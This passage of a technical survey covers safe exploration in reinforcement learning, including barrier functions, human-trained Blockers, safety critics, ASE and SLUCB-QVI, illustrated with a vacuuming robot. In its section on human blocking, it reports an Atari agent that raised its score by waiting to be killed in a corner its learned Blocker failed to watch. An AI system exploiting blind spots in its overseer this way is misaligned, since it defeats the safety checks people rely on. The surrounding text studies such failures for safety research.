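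Another option is to use some labels to check actions that SABRE already classifies as safe. Haroon and Fleming do something similar for recorded data, using labels on 200 randomly chosen episodes to limit the share of unsafe episodes in a training set. Their guarantee comes from the random sample, so it doesn't depend on how good their scoring model is. It requires correct labels, and they took theirs from the benchmark's cost function to keep labelling errors out of the results.

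The robot could choose 300 moves at random from those its finished policy makes and ask its owner whether each is safe. Asking adds no risk if it happens before the robot follows the policy for real, for example with states collected in a simulator. If all 300 answers were "safe", the rule of three would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the policy's moves are unsafe. Even a 1% rate would be too high for long runs, though, because the chance of at least one unsafe move grows with the number of moves.

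## What does it take to avoid unsafe actions during learning?

A learner can avoid every unsafe action only if it knows something about safety before it starts. Without that knowledge, it will take some unsafe actions, but it can still limit how many.

### The first-step argument

Suppose someone switches on the vacuuming robot at a spot where only one of its four possible moves is safe. The robot has no labels yet, so its choice can't depend on which move is safe. Whatever algorithm it uses, there is at least one move that it picks with a probability of 25% or less. If that move is the safe one, the robot's first action is unsafe with a probability of at least 75%.

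The risk of unsafe actions continues after the first step. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) considers model-free agents, which don't predict the effects of their actions. Without prior knowledge, such an agent avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) concludes that an agent can't avoid all failures if it learns purely by acting and gets only a yes-or-no signal of failure.

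Methods that avoid all unsafe actions during learning therefore start with some knowledge. It comes in several forms, which designers often combine:

- A set of states that the agent knows to be safe, as in SafeMDP and SNO-MDP.
- A class of candidate safety functions. This is enough for a first move only if some action is safe under every candidate, for example because they all treat level floor as safe.
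- A person who blocks unsafe actions or labels them in advance. SABRE, which took no unsafe actions in its experiment, relied on an expert's labels together with a known safe policy.
- Failures that happened elsewhere, in a simulator or in recorded data.
- A cautious prior policy or an emergency stop, which a later section covers.

### Learning from a limited amount of damage

In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) do without all of these and accept some harm instead. Their learner has no safe policy or model of the dynamics. After each action, it receives a reward and a damage bit, which is 1 if something went wrong and 0 otherwise. It initially assumes that every action is safe and rules out those that turn out not to be, whereas SafeMDP starts with a few safe states and adds to them.

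It records its findings in a *barrier function*, B(s, a), with one entry for each action in each state. The correct value is 0 if, after taking action a in state s, some policy can avoid damage for ever with certainty. It is −∞ if no policy can. Every entry starts at 0. When action a in state s leads to state s′ with damage bit d, the learner makes this update:

B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′)

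The middle term is 0 if there was no damage and −∞ if there was. The last term is −∞ only if the learner has already ruled out every action in the next state. Once an entry drops to −∞, it stays there.

The last term lets the learner deal with delayed harm. Suppose a hallway leads to a polished slope above the stairs, where the robot can roll or brake, and either can end in a fall. The robot rules out "roll" after it falls while rolling, and "brake" after it falls while braking. The next time it moves from the hallway onto the slope, it has no actions left there, so it also rules out "forward" in the hallway, even though that move did no damage itself.

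If the damage bit is always correct, the learner never removes a safe action, because a safe action can't cause damage and leads only to states that still have at least one safe action. But a single false alarm would remove a safe action permanently. Safety is also defined so strictly that an action with a one-in-a-million chance of damage counts as unsafe. If every action carries some small risk, the learner eventually removes them all.

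Castellano and colleagues prove that safety and reward separate. For any policy, they define a combined value that includes both the discounted reward and an infinite penalty for damage, and show that

combined value = expected reward + barrier value

provided that rewards are bounded. If the policy is safe, the barrier value is 0 and only the reward counts. If it isn't, the total is −∞ however high the reward. The learner can therefore fill in the barrier function without looking at rewards. The robot could also keep the same barrier function for a new task in the same house, such as mopping, if the same events still counted as damage.

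The expected number of samples the learner needs to find every unsafe action is at most

(L + 1) · |S||A| / ρ · log(|S||A| + 1)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The lag L is the largest number of steps that can pass before an unsafe action shows its damage. The number ρ is a lower limit on the probability of any transition that can happen at all, including one that does damage. The learner draws states and actions at random, so it reaches a given pair about once in |S||A| samples. An unsafe pair may then reveal itself only once in 1/ρ tries. The logarithm reflects the time it takes to find the last few unsafe pairs, which random draws seldom hit.

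For a floor with 100 squares, 4 moves, a lag of 1 and ρ = 0.02, the bound is about 240,000 samples. Castellano and colleagues use the same figure as an upper bound on the expected exposure, the number of times the learner takes an unsafe action, whether or not harm follows. They acknowledge the bound is loose. The number of accidents is far smaller, because each accident rules out the action that caused it. If 20 of the 400 square-move pairs are unsafe, there can be at most 20 accidents.

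Learning a near-optimal policy usually takes many more samples than finding an unsafe action. The learner has to estimate average rewards accurately to find a near-optimal policy, but it can identify an unsafe action after seeing something go wrong just once.

However, the bound assumes that the learner can sample any action in any state at each step, regardless of where the last transition ended. Somebody would have to carry a physical robot back to the top of the stairs again and again. A robot that moves around by itself could also end up on the slope with every action ruled out. It would still have to do something, and could fall again.

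The learner also can't tell when it has finished, because it knows neither L nor ρ. A designer who knew both could multiply the bound by 1 + log(1/δ), which is about 4 for 95% confidence. In the example, the robot would then need about 960,000 samples.

In their own experiment, Castellano and colleagues used ordinary episodes instead of free sampling. A simulated robot moved around a 5-by-5-metre area with an obstacle in the middle and learned the barrier function in 2 million episodes, each starting at a random position. They then gave the robot the new task of reaching a goal. With the barrier function, it succeeded in all 100 test runs at every stage of training they examined. With standard Q-learning, a common algorithm that learns the value of each action, it succeeded in 49 of 100 runs after 20,000 episodes and again after 50,000. This comparison overstates the barrier function's advantage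 because it leaves out the 2 million episodes the robot spent learning the function.

### How many tries expose an unsafe action?

Suppose an action does damage on 2% of tries, independently each time. A learner that tolerates no damage rules the action out after the first accident, which takes 1/0.02 = 50 tries on average. All of these tries count as exposure, though only the last does damage. The number of tries varies a lot, and there is about a 5% chance that the first 148 pass without an accident. Actions that rarely do damage account for most of the exposure, since an action that does damage once in 1,000 tries takes 1,000 tries on average to rule out.

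Now suppose the designer tolerates a damage rate of up to 5%. One accident no longer shows that an action is unsafe, so Castellano and colleagues use a sequential probability ratio test, which builds on the work of the statistician Abraham Wald. The test compares how well two damage rates explain the record so far. One is the tolerated rate of 5%, and the other is lower by a chosen slack. With a slack of 0.025, the lower rate is 2.5%, and the learner keeps a running score for the action:

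- After a try with damage, it adds ln(0.05/0.025), or about 0.693.
- After a try without damage, it adds ln(0.95/0.975), or about −0.026.

The learner discards the action when the score reaches ln(1/0.05), or about 3. Here 0.05 is the highest chance the designer accepts of discarding an action whose damage rate is 2.5% or less. Five accidents in a row are enough to reach the threshold, and about 27 safe tries cancel out one accident.

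If the true rate is just above 5%, the score rises by an average of 0.05 × 0.693 − 0.95 × 0.026, or about 0.01 per try, so it takes about 300 tries to reach 3. Castellano and colleagues' formula adds one more try, giving an upper limit of about 301 on the average number of tries. That limit is slightly too low, because the score can cross the threshold only after an accident and usually overshoots it. Allowing for the largest possible overshoot raises the limit to about 370.

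An action with a 5% damage rate causes about 15 accidents in 301 tries before the learner gives it up. The test has at most a 5% chance of ever removing the action with a 2% damage rate. It guarantees neither result for rates between 2.5% and 5%. The test never classifies an action as safe, so the learner has to keep counting.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm. An owner might put up with 15 scuffed skirting boards, but a single fall down the stairs could destroy the robot.

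### A person who blocks unsafe actions

Saunders and colleagues had earlier tried to prevent the accidents altogether by having a person watch the agent. They used three Atari games and declared certain events catastrophic. The agent must not move its paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shoot its own barriers in Space Invaders, or lose a life on the first level of Road Runner. Training had three stages:

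1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watched a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.
2. A neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate the person's yes-or-no decisions.
3. The Blocker took over from the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The Blocker learned from both safe and catastrophic actions, although the catastrophic ones never took effect. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent learned to play well with no catastrophes, while agents without oversight had more than 10,000 in each game.

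Road Runner was harder. Without oversight, the agent died about 50 times in 10,000 frames. Under an early version of the Blocker, deaths were rare until the agent had played 16 million frames. It then learned to score more points by waiting in the top right corner for its pursuer to kill it, and the Blocker didn't detect the danger there. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, then retrained the Blocker. This cut the rate to about 1 death in 10,000 frames, which is still about 100 deaths in a million.

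The agent never became safe enough to run without the Blocker. In Pong, it kept attempting catastrophic actions in about 1 episode in 100. It stopped only when Saunders and colleagues turned off both learning and random action selection, which suggests that continued training made the agent forget what it had learned about danger.

The main obstacle to using this method more widely is the person's time, which is the product of three numbers:

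time = seconds per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, the person had to watch for 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. If the agent already avoided most catastrophes, it might attempt one only once in 100,000 observations, and the person would have to watch for about 110 days. This supervision takes longer with a careful agent because the Blocker still needs examples of what to block.

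The agent could also avoid all three catastrophes at the last moment. A person who saw the robot already sliding towards the stairs would be too late to stop it.

### Safety critics

A safety critic is a neural network that estimates how likely the agent is to fail later if it takes a given action now. Like the Blocker, it learns from yes-or-no signals, but these come from actual failures. In its usual form, designers train it to satisfy

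Q(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure, and otherwise γ × the average of Q(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount slightly or well below 1. The agent rejects actions whose estimate is above a chosen limit.

The critic is closely related to the barrier function. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the barrier method, shows that a policy's barrier value is 0 exactly when its probability of ever causing damage is 0. A critic estimates the probability itself, so it can allow small risks. It can also generalise to states the agent hasn't visited, but its estimates may be wrong.

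SQRL and Recovery RL both use critics, but they differ in how the critic gets its first examples of failure. SQRL (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, *Learning to be Safe*, 2020) trains the critic on an easier or less dangerous task, where failures are tolerable. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) starts from recorded violations, some of them collected by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. It also trains a separate recovery policy, which takes over when the critic's estimate of the risk is too high.

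Conservative safety critics (CSC), a method by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, can start without any examples. The critic learns from the agent's own failures, and its training pushes up the risk estimates for actions that the current policy favours, so these estimates tend to be too high.

| Method | Test | Failures during learning |
|---|---|---|
| SQRL | Simulated navigation between lava pits | Fell in about 1% of episodes |
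| SQRL | Simulated four-legged robot learning to walk faster | Fell about 5% of the time, compared with about 15% without a critic |
| Recovery RL | Six simulated tasks | 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method |
| Recovery RL | Surgical robot arm avoiding obstacles | 3 times as many successes per violation as the next best method |
| CSC | Five simulated robot tasks | Failure rate up to 50% lower than earlier safe exploration methods |

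These figures for SQRL and Recovery RL leave out the failures that supplied the critic's first examples. Recovery RL's measure can also improve because the agent succeeds more often, even if it violates the constraints just as often. But moving failures to a simulator or a supervised session can be worthwhile if they do less harm there.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that SQRL keeps the risk below its limit during learning, but only if the critic is exactly right and its earlier training covered every situation that comes up later. They don't make these assumptions in their experiments.

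The discount also makes distant failures look unlikely. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) gives SQRL's discount as 0.7 per step. A fall certain to happen in nine steps would then have an estimated risk of 0.7⁹, or about 4%, so the agent would accept it under a 5% limit. The same paper found that SQRL could separate safe from unsafe states fairly well, but only with the right limit.

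Even an accurate warning may come too late to prevent a violation. When Recovery RL's agent violated a constraint, the critic had usually detected the danger and the recovery policy was already in control, but it couldn't get the agent to safety.

CSC's agent had failures even when the permitted failure rate was zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute them mainly to errors in the critic early in training, and the failure rate fell below the specified limits after about 500 episodes. They also prove that if the limit tightens over time in the right way, the total number of failures grows at most in proportion to √(|S||A|T), where T is the number of samples, so quadrupling the number of samples at most doubles this bound. The barrier method's bound on exposure doesn't grow with the number of samples, but the method needs a separate entry for every state and action.

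### Work since 2025

Later research on human intervention tries to get more out of each intervention and to reduce the operator's work. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several of these methods. ThriftyDAgger uses novelty and estimated risk to decide when a person should step in. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the person's decision to step in serves as a yes-or-no label, and the correction that follows need not be close to the best one. Most of these systems still need an operator to keep watch, decide when to act and supply the correction. In *UniIntervene++*, a second agent learns when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control, and a person remains ready to take over if that agent fails.

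Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present SOOPER, an algorithm that improves on a cautious prior policy. They measured average total cost instead of counting violations. On five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the prior policy had trained on, SOOPER's highest recorded cost during training stayed within the budget. They then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car stayed within its cost budget throughout training and ended with about twice the prior policy's reward.

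A cost budget can still allow some unsafe actions, so these results are not evidence of zero violations. SOOPER's proof also assumes that the cost changes gradually from one state to the next, which rules out a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the stairs.

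## What changes when the consequences of actions are random and unknown?

An agent that knows exactly where each action leads can plan its way back before it moves. If the outcomes are random, the plan has to cover every place where the agent might end up. If the agent doesn't know how the outcomes vary, it has to learn this by acting.

### Checking the way back

SafeMDP, the algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues that grows a safe region from numeric readings, knows the deterministic dynamics f(s, a). A new state joins its region only if the agent can also get there and come back. Let H be the home region, which holds the states that have already passed these tests, and let S be the larger set of states whose readings show that they are safe in themselves. The states within one step of H are

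Reach(H) = H ∪ {s : s = f(s′, a) for some s′ in H and some action a}

and the states from which the agent can return to H in one step are

Return(S, H) = H ∪ {s in S : f(s, a) is in H for some action a}

To find longer ways back, the algorithm applies Return again, with the previous result in place of H, until the set stops growing.

Here is a floor with six squares:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
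| Upper level | A (charging dock) | B | C |
| Lower level | D (stairs) | E | F |

A 3-centimetre step leads down from B to E, and the vacuuming robot can roll down it but not climb back up. A ramp joins C and F in both directions. H contains A and B, and readings show that C, E and F are safe. Before it moves, the robot checks two things:

1. It can reach C and E from B in one move.
2. It can return from C in one move, from F in two (through C) and from E in three (through F and C).

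C and E pass, so they join H, and F joins in the next round. If the robot had no reading for F yet, E would fail the test. The robot could roll down the step without harm, but it would then be stuck at the bottom.

### When moves slip

Now suppose the robot sometimes slips, with probabilities it knows. When it moves from B towards C, it slides off the step and ends on E 1 time in 20. The floor at E is polished and slopes towards the stairs, so when the robot moves from E towards F, it rolls back onto D 1 time in 10.

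E is no longer returnable, because the only way out might end on the stairs. The robot also can't go to C, even though C is safe and has a reliable way back, because it might land on E instead. It has to stay on A and B.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) defines the two sets for moves like these. A state is returnable if some action has a chance of bringing the agent closer to home and no chance of taking it outside the returnable set. So a robot whose wheels spin uselessly half the time can keep trying, and it gets back with probability 1. The agent can move somewhere new only if every state it might land in is returnable.

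Their agent knows the slip probabilities and learns about safety from numeric readings. For continuous states, they assume slips follow a normal distribution. Such a slip could in principle carry the robot any distance, so every action has some chance of taking it out of a bounded region. They drop the return requirement in this case, so the agent might get stuck.

### How small risks add up

A designer who finds it too strict to rule out every possible accident could allow a small risk at each step. If each action is safe with probability at least 0.99, whatever happened before, then T actions in a row are all safe with probability at least 0.99ᵀ. The table shows how quickly this guarantee weakens:

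| Each action safe with probability | 50 actions | 100 actions | 500 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 36.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 95.1% | 90.5% | 60.6% |
| 0.9999 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 95.1% |

These figures also assume that the agent always has an action that is safe enough. On the slippery floor, moving from B towards C does no harm in itself, but if the robot lands on E and has to keep moving, its best action is only 90% safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that stopping at the last moment isn't a general solution either. A policy has to be safe over an unlimited horizon, even when the dynamics are deterministic.

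One remedy is to divide the total risk among the steps. To keep the chance of any accident in 50 steps to at most 5%, the designer can limit the chance at each step to 0.1%. This works because the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality). If accidents are independent, this limit is only slightly stricter than necessary, since the exact limit would be 0.103%.

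The method is too cautious when accidents cluster in a few runs, because the sum counts every accident in the same bad run. According to the survey by Wachi and colleagues, most earlier work nevertheless relies on approximations or extra assumptions because the joint requirement is hard to handle directly.

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, avoid the approximation by adding one bit to the state that records whether the run has been safe so far. The agent incurs a cost of 1 only when it first enters an unsafe state. The total cost of a run is therefore either 0 or 1, and its expected value is exactly the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state. This turns the long-term requirement into a limit on expected total cost, which a Lagrangian method can handle.

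The same technique works for runs that never end if the chance of a first accident shrinks fast enough from step to step. For example, if that chance is 2.5% at the first step and halves at each later step, the total chance of an accident never exceeds 5%. But the method plans with a known model of the dynamics and a known safe region.

### A chosen probability of getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, dealt with dynamics that the agent doesn't fully know. Their agent holds a belief, which gives a probability to each version of the dynamics that might be true. Somebody recalls it at a random time, and it must then get back to its starting point. An exploration policy is safe enough if some return policy satisfies

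Pr{the agent gets home after the recall} ≥ p

where the probability covers both the randomness of the moves and the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics. The designer chooses p. They don't demand p = 1 because most real machines always have some small chance of breaking down.

They reject three simpler definitions:

- **A list of safe states and actions.** The same action can be part of a safe policy and an unsafe one. Crossing a weak floorboard once may be fine when crossing it 20 times is not.
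- **A way back in every possible world.** The robot might know that either the left or the right door leads home, and that the other is a trap. A way back certainly exists, but the robot doesn't know which one it is.
- **A way back under the average dynamics.** Suppose a ramp is either always climbable or never climbable, with equal probability. On average, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a robot that kept trying would seem certain to get home. Its real chance is 50%.

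Moldovan and Abbeel prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy meets the requirement. A fast general method for this problem would also solve a large class of puzzles for which no fast method is known. Their proof uses one of these puzzles, 3SAT, which asks whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every clause in a list has at least one true option out of three. They turn each clause into a stage on the way home, with one room for each option. The agent can leave a room only if its option is true, and it believes all combinations of values are equally likely. It therefore has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

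Their algorithm solves a stricter problem instead. It plans with the average dynamics but subtracts a penalty for each move whose outcome is uncertain, and they prove that the penalised chance of getting home never overstates the true one. The algorithm uses one linear program to find the best return policy, then another to find the best exploration policy that keeps the penalised chance above p.

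The ramp example shows how cautious this is. If the ramp is climbable with probability q, the penalty is 2q(1 − q) per attempt. Under the average dynamics, the robot needs 1/q attempts, so the total penalty is 2(1 − q). For q = 0.8, the algorithm estimates a 60% chance of getting home when the true chance is 80%, which doubles the probability of failure. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same doubling in their grid-world experiment.

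They also simulated a rover exploring 2 square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. It could drive down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. The table shows how much it learned about the terrain, measured as the reduction in the entropy of its height map:

| Required chance of return | Information gained |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

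The rover with no requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover required to have a 98% chance of return under the average dynamics, without the penalty, did just as badly.

Two features limit how far this result applies to other tasks. The algorithm had the rule for working out possible moves from heights, so only the terrain was uncertain. It also plans again after every step, treating the rover's current position as its new home. The chosen probability therefore applies to each plan separately, and the risk can compound over 15,000 steps.

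### ASE: practising where it is safe

In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) wanted a guarantee that covers all of learning, however long it lasts. Their example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. Their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), takes a similar approach when the dynamics are random and unknown.

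Suppose the kitchen and the landing have the same slippery tiles. The designer tells the robot that "forward" in the kitchen is analogous to "forward" on the landing, and that sliding one square too far in one place corresponds to sliding one square too far in the other. Formally, the designer supplies a function α that matches up the outcomes and a number Δ that limits how much their probabilities differ:

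Σ |T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s′))| ≤ Δ

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, the sum runs over all next states s′, and s̃ and ã are the analogous state and action. If Δ is 0, a try in the kitchen is as informative as a try on the landing.

To move safely, the robot must know every square where it could end up, including unlikely ones. No amount of data could establish this if outcomes could be arbitrarily rare, so ASE assumes that every possible outcome has at least a known probability τ. With τ = 0.05, the chance of not seeing a possible outcome in 90 tries is less than 1%. If the robot has slid one or two squares in the kitchen but never three, after enough tries it can conclude that it won't slide three on the landing. The analogy must be close, because if the probabilities in the two places differed by as much as τ, an outcome that is possible on the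 landing might never occur in the kitchen. The proof requires Δ to be at most τ/4 for the moves on a return path.

ASE keeps a set of state-action pairs that it knows to be safe. The set is closed, which means that no action in it can lead to a state without another action in the set. To add a pair at the edge, ASE must show that a safe path leads back from every possible outcome. It chooses what to do as follows:

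1. It works out an optimistic policy, which would be best if the unknown dynamics were as favourable as the data allow.
2. If all the actions on that policy's path are in the safe set, the agent follows it.
3. If not, the agent practises analogous actions inside the safe set, choosing only those that could help to clear the path.
4. Once the path is clear, a separate policy takes the agent back to it.

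ASE needs a lot of prior knowledge. It starts with a closed set of safe actions that lets the agent move freely between its states. The analogies must cover a return path from each new action, and the agent must be able to travel between safe states in a reasonable number of steps. ASE also needs the reward function, which marks dangerous actions with a negative reward. Rolling off the top step is therefore marked as dangerous from the start, and the robot has to learn only which harmless-looking moves could later force it off.

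In return, Roderick and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action, even in an endless run. They contrast this with a guarantee that applies to each step separately, under which the agent will eventually do something dangerous if it runs long enough. ASE's risk doesn't compound because δ covers only the chance that the data are misleading. If the estimates are right, no permitted action can lead to danger. But if every action had a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, no closed safe set would exist and ASE could not start.

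The proof also gives an upper limit on the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than the best safe policy. This limit is polynomial in the size of the problem but enormous. With a discount of 0.99 per step and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula requires more than 200 billion tries of each state-action pair, multiplied by the number of states, before counting constants. Roderick and colleagues say they didn't aim for a tight bound, and they used more realistic settings in their experiments.

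They tested ASE on a grid world of five islands surrounded by dangerous squares, and on a platform game with sand, ice and concrete, where a bad jump could doom the agent before it landed. The comparison included three standard exploration algorithms that ignore safety but could use the same analogies. The table gives the number of unsafe states they entered:

| Algorithm | Grid world | Platform game |
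|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| ASE | 0 | 0 |

Versions of R-Max and ε-greedy restricted to actions in ASE's safe set also entered no unsafe states, but they took many more poor actions than ASE before they settled on a good policy. Restricting actions to the safe set was therefore enough to prevent unsafe states, and ASE learned faster because of how it chose what to practise.

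### Learning continuous dynamics

ASE keeps a separate record for every state and action, which is impossible when positions and speeds vary continuously. Three recent methods instead assume that the dynamics are smooth, so one measurement gives information about similar situations.

In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) start with at least one control, or plan of action, known to be safe. Their method runs a control many times and estimates where the system will be at each moment, how likely it is to be inside the safe region, and how likely it is to end where somebody can reset it. Among the controls whose lowest plausible probabilities of safety and reset are high enough, it then picks the one with the most uncertain estimates.

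With high probability, every control the method tries keeps the system in the safe region with probability at least 1 − ε at each moment. This guarantee applies to each moment separately, so the chance that a run leaves the region at some point can be much higher than ε. For example, if each run has ten phases and a different tenth of the runs is outside the region in each phase, then 90% of runs are inside at every moment, but every run leaves at some point.

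In a simulation of a moving object with random disturbances, stricter limits made the method explore fewer controls and predict safety less accurately. For 1,000 test controls, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probability was 0.70 when ε was 0.1, compared with 0.002 when there was no limit. Much of this error probably comes from underestimating the probability of safety, since this kind of regression's predictions move towards zero far from its data.

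*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) does not require resets. Its algorithm, SageDynX, uses a Gaussian process to keep a set of all dynamics that fit the data. It follows a plan only if the plan stays within the constraints and ends in a known safe set under all of these dynamics. The plan must also lead somewhere informative under at least one of them. The machine collects new data if it gets there, and if it ends up elsewhere, the difference between the planned and actual paths is itself informative.

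They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine stays within its constraints at all times and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. As with ASE, the risk doesn't compound, because they assume random disturbances never exceed a known size. In simulations of a drone and a racing car, the performance gap between SageDynX and a controller with perfect knowledge was about a tenth of the gap for two simpler methods.

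SBSRL, an algorithm by Vignola and colleagues, replaces the set of all plausible dynamics with a finite random sample. A policy must meet a slightly tightened cost budget under every sampled model. If the sample is large enough, at least one model is probably close to the truth, and the tightening covers the remaining difference. The required sample can be huge. If a random model had a 1% chance of being close in each of four state variables, the method would need about 300 million models for 95% confidence. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice.

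SBSRL met its budget throughout training on two simulated balancing tasks, while a version that planned with only the average model exceeded the budget on both. On a real remote-controlled car, SBSRL improved on the starting policy and stayed within budget over three runs. The car experiment used a group of neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. The guarantee covers only the expected total cost per episode.

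### One unknown exchanged for another

None of these three methods has to learn what counts as unsafe. Together with the earlier ones, they compare as follows:

| Method | What it knows about safety | What it knows about the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Shinde and colleagues | A threshold; it learns safety values from numeric readings | The probability of every outcome |
| ASE | Which actions are immediately dangerous | Analogies and a minimum probability |
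| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | The safe region | Smoothness |
| SageDynX | The limits on states and actions | Smoothness and the largest possible disturbance |
| SBSRL | The cost function | Smoothness and the type of noise |

The last four don't require known dynamics, but they do require a known safety constraint. They check that each plan satisfies this constraint under every plausible version of the dynamics. For the vacuuming robot, somebody would have to supply a rule that recognises every stair, cord and belonging, which the owner's labels were meant to replace.

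The exchange makes the learning problem much easier. The robot can measure where it ended up after every move, so it learns about how the wheels slip even from a move that is certain to be safe. The "safe" label for such a move gives it no new information.

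## What can stand in for a policy already known to be safe?

When SABRE can't identify a safe action, it falls back on a policy already known to be safe, such as staying put. This is reasonable for a vacuuming robot on a level floor, because it can stop its wheels and wait.

Some tasks have no policy that is safe in every state. The LoBiSaRL paper gives the example of a car travelling at 100 km/h, one metre from a wall. The car will hit the wall in about 0.04 seconds, and stopping would take nearly 50 metres even with hard braking, so every action leads to a crash.

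The car had safe options a few seconds earlier. A learner could therefore use a fallback that works only in some states, if it hands over control early enough. Of the four methods below, the first has the strictest requirements for its fallback, and the last needs no ready-made policy.

### A safe action with a known margin

Amani and colleagues assume more than a known safe policy. Their agent knows one safe action in every state and how far that action's cost is below the limit. Their algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, uses this gap to work out which other actions are safe.

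Each action has a cost between 0 and 1 and is safe if the cost is at most τ. The cost is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. SLUCB-QVI splits an action's features into a part that points in the same direction as the safe action's features and a part at right angles to it. It knows the cost of the first part exactly, because it knows the cost of the safe action. It estimates the cost of the second part from noisy readings, and allows the action if

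known part + estimated part + margin of error ≤ τ

Suppose the robot's safe action is to stand still, which has a cost of 0.1, and the limit is 0.5. Rolling at a fraction v of full speed has a cost of 0.1 + wv, where w is unknown. At first the robot knows only that w is at most 4, so it may roll at up to a tenth of full speed. From readings at that speed, it learns that w is at most 1, which allows 40% of full speed. After further readings, it learns that w is at most 0.4 and may roll at full speed.

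The set of allowed actions can grow like this only if there are intermediate actions to try. A robot that could only stand still or roll at full speed might stand still forever, even if full speed were safe. SLUCB-QVI therefore assumes that the agent can choose any blend of the safe action and another available action. A randomised version, RSLUCB-QVI, doesn't need this assumption. With it, the robot might roll at full speed with a probability of 10% and otherwise stand still. But RSLUCB-QVI limits only the average cost over these random choices, so the action the robot takes can exceed the limit.

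Amani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SLUCB-QVI never takes an unsafe action. They also bound its regret, the total expected reward it loses over K episodes compared with the best safe policy. For d features and a horizon of T, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is at most on the order of

κ T² √(d³K), where κ = 1 + 2T/m

Here m is the smallest margin, across all states, between the safe action's cost and the limit. The average loss per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

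The factor κ reflects how much caution slows learning. Many learning algorithms add a bonus to the estimated value of unfamiliar actions so that the agent tries them. SLUCB-QVI needs a larger bonus because its allowed set may not include the best safe action yet, and the agent has to explore towards that action using the ones it may take. With T = 50, κ is 251 for a margin of 0.4 and 2,501 for a margin of 0.04. At the smaller margin, the agent would need about 100 times as many episodes to reach the same bound on its average loss.

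An agent that doesn't know the margin m can estimate it by repeating the safe action and averaging the readings. After n repetitions, it checks whether the average plus 6√(ln K / n) is below the limit, where K is the number of episodes. Once it is, the agent uses 4√(ln K / n) as a cautious estimate of the margin. This takes between 16 ln K / m² and 64 ln K / m² repetitions, or roughly 900 to 3,700 for a margin of 0.4 and 10,000 episodes.

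However, the agent needs a separate estimate for each state at each step of the episode. On a floor with 100 squares and episodes of 50 steps, that would take at least 4.6 million repetitions, while 10,000 episodes contain only 500,000 actions. The procedure is therefore practical only if there are few states or many of them share the same margin.

Yes-or-no labels could replace the numeric readings if the cost were a probability. In one of Amani and colleagues' tests, a simulated agent crosses a frozen lake and slips sideways on one move in ten. The cost of a move is its probability of ending in a danger state, and the limit is 0.1. A label of 0 or 1 would be a noisy reading of that cost, and the theory allows noisy readings. But the guarantee would be weak, because 50 independent moves at the limit would all be safe only 0.5% of the time.

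Deterministic labels don't fit the theory's linear model. If standing still were always labeled 0 and full speed always labeled 1, the model would predict ½ for half speed, but a deterministic yes-or-no label must be 0 or 1.

### An emergency stop

MASE, which Wachi and colleagues presented in 2023, gives the agent an emergency stop that returns it to its starting point from any state. The agent may use it only when no ordinary action is certain enough to be safe. MASE works as follows:

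1. For each action, the agent adds the estimated cost μ to the margin of error Γ. It may take the action if the sum, capped at 1, is within the current limit.
2. It takes one of these actions and observes the reward, the cost and the next state.
3. If it has no allowed action in the next state, it makes an emergency stop and the episode ends.
4. The action that led there receives a penalty of −c/Γ instead of its reward, where Γ is the smallest margin of error in the new state and c is a constant.
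5. After the episode, the agent updates its estimates and recalculates the penalties for earlier stops.

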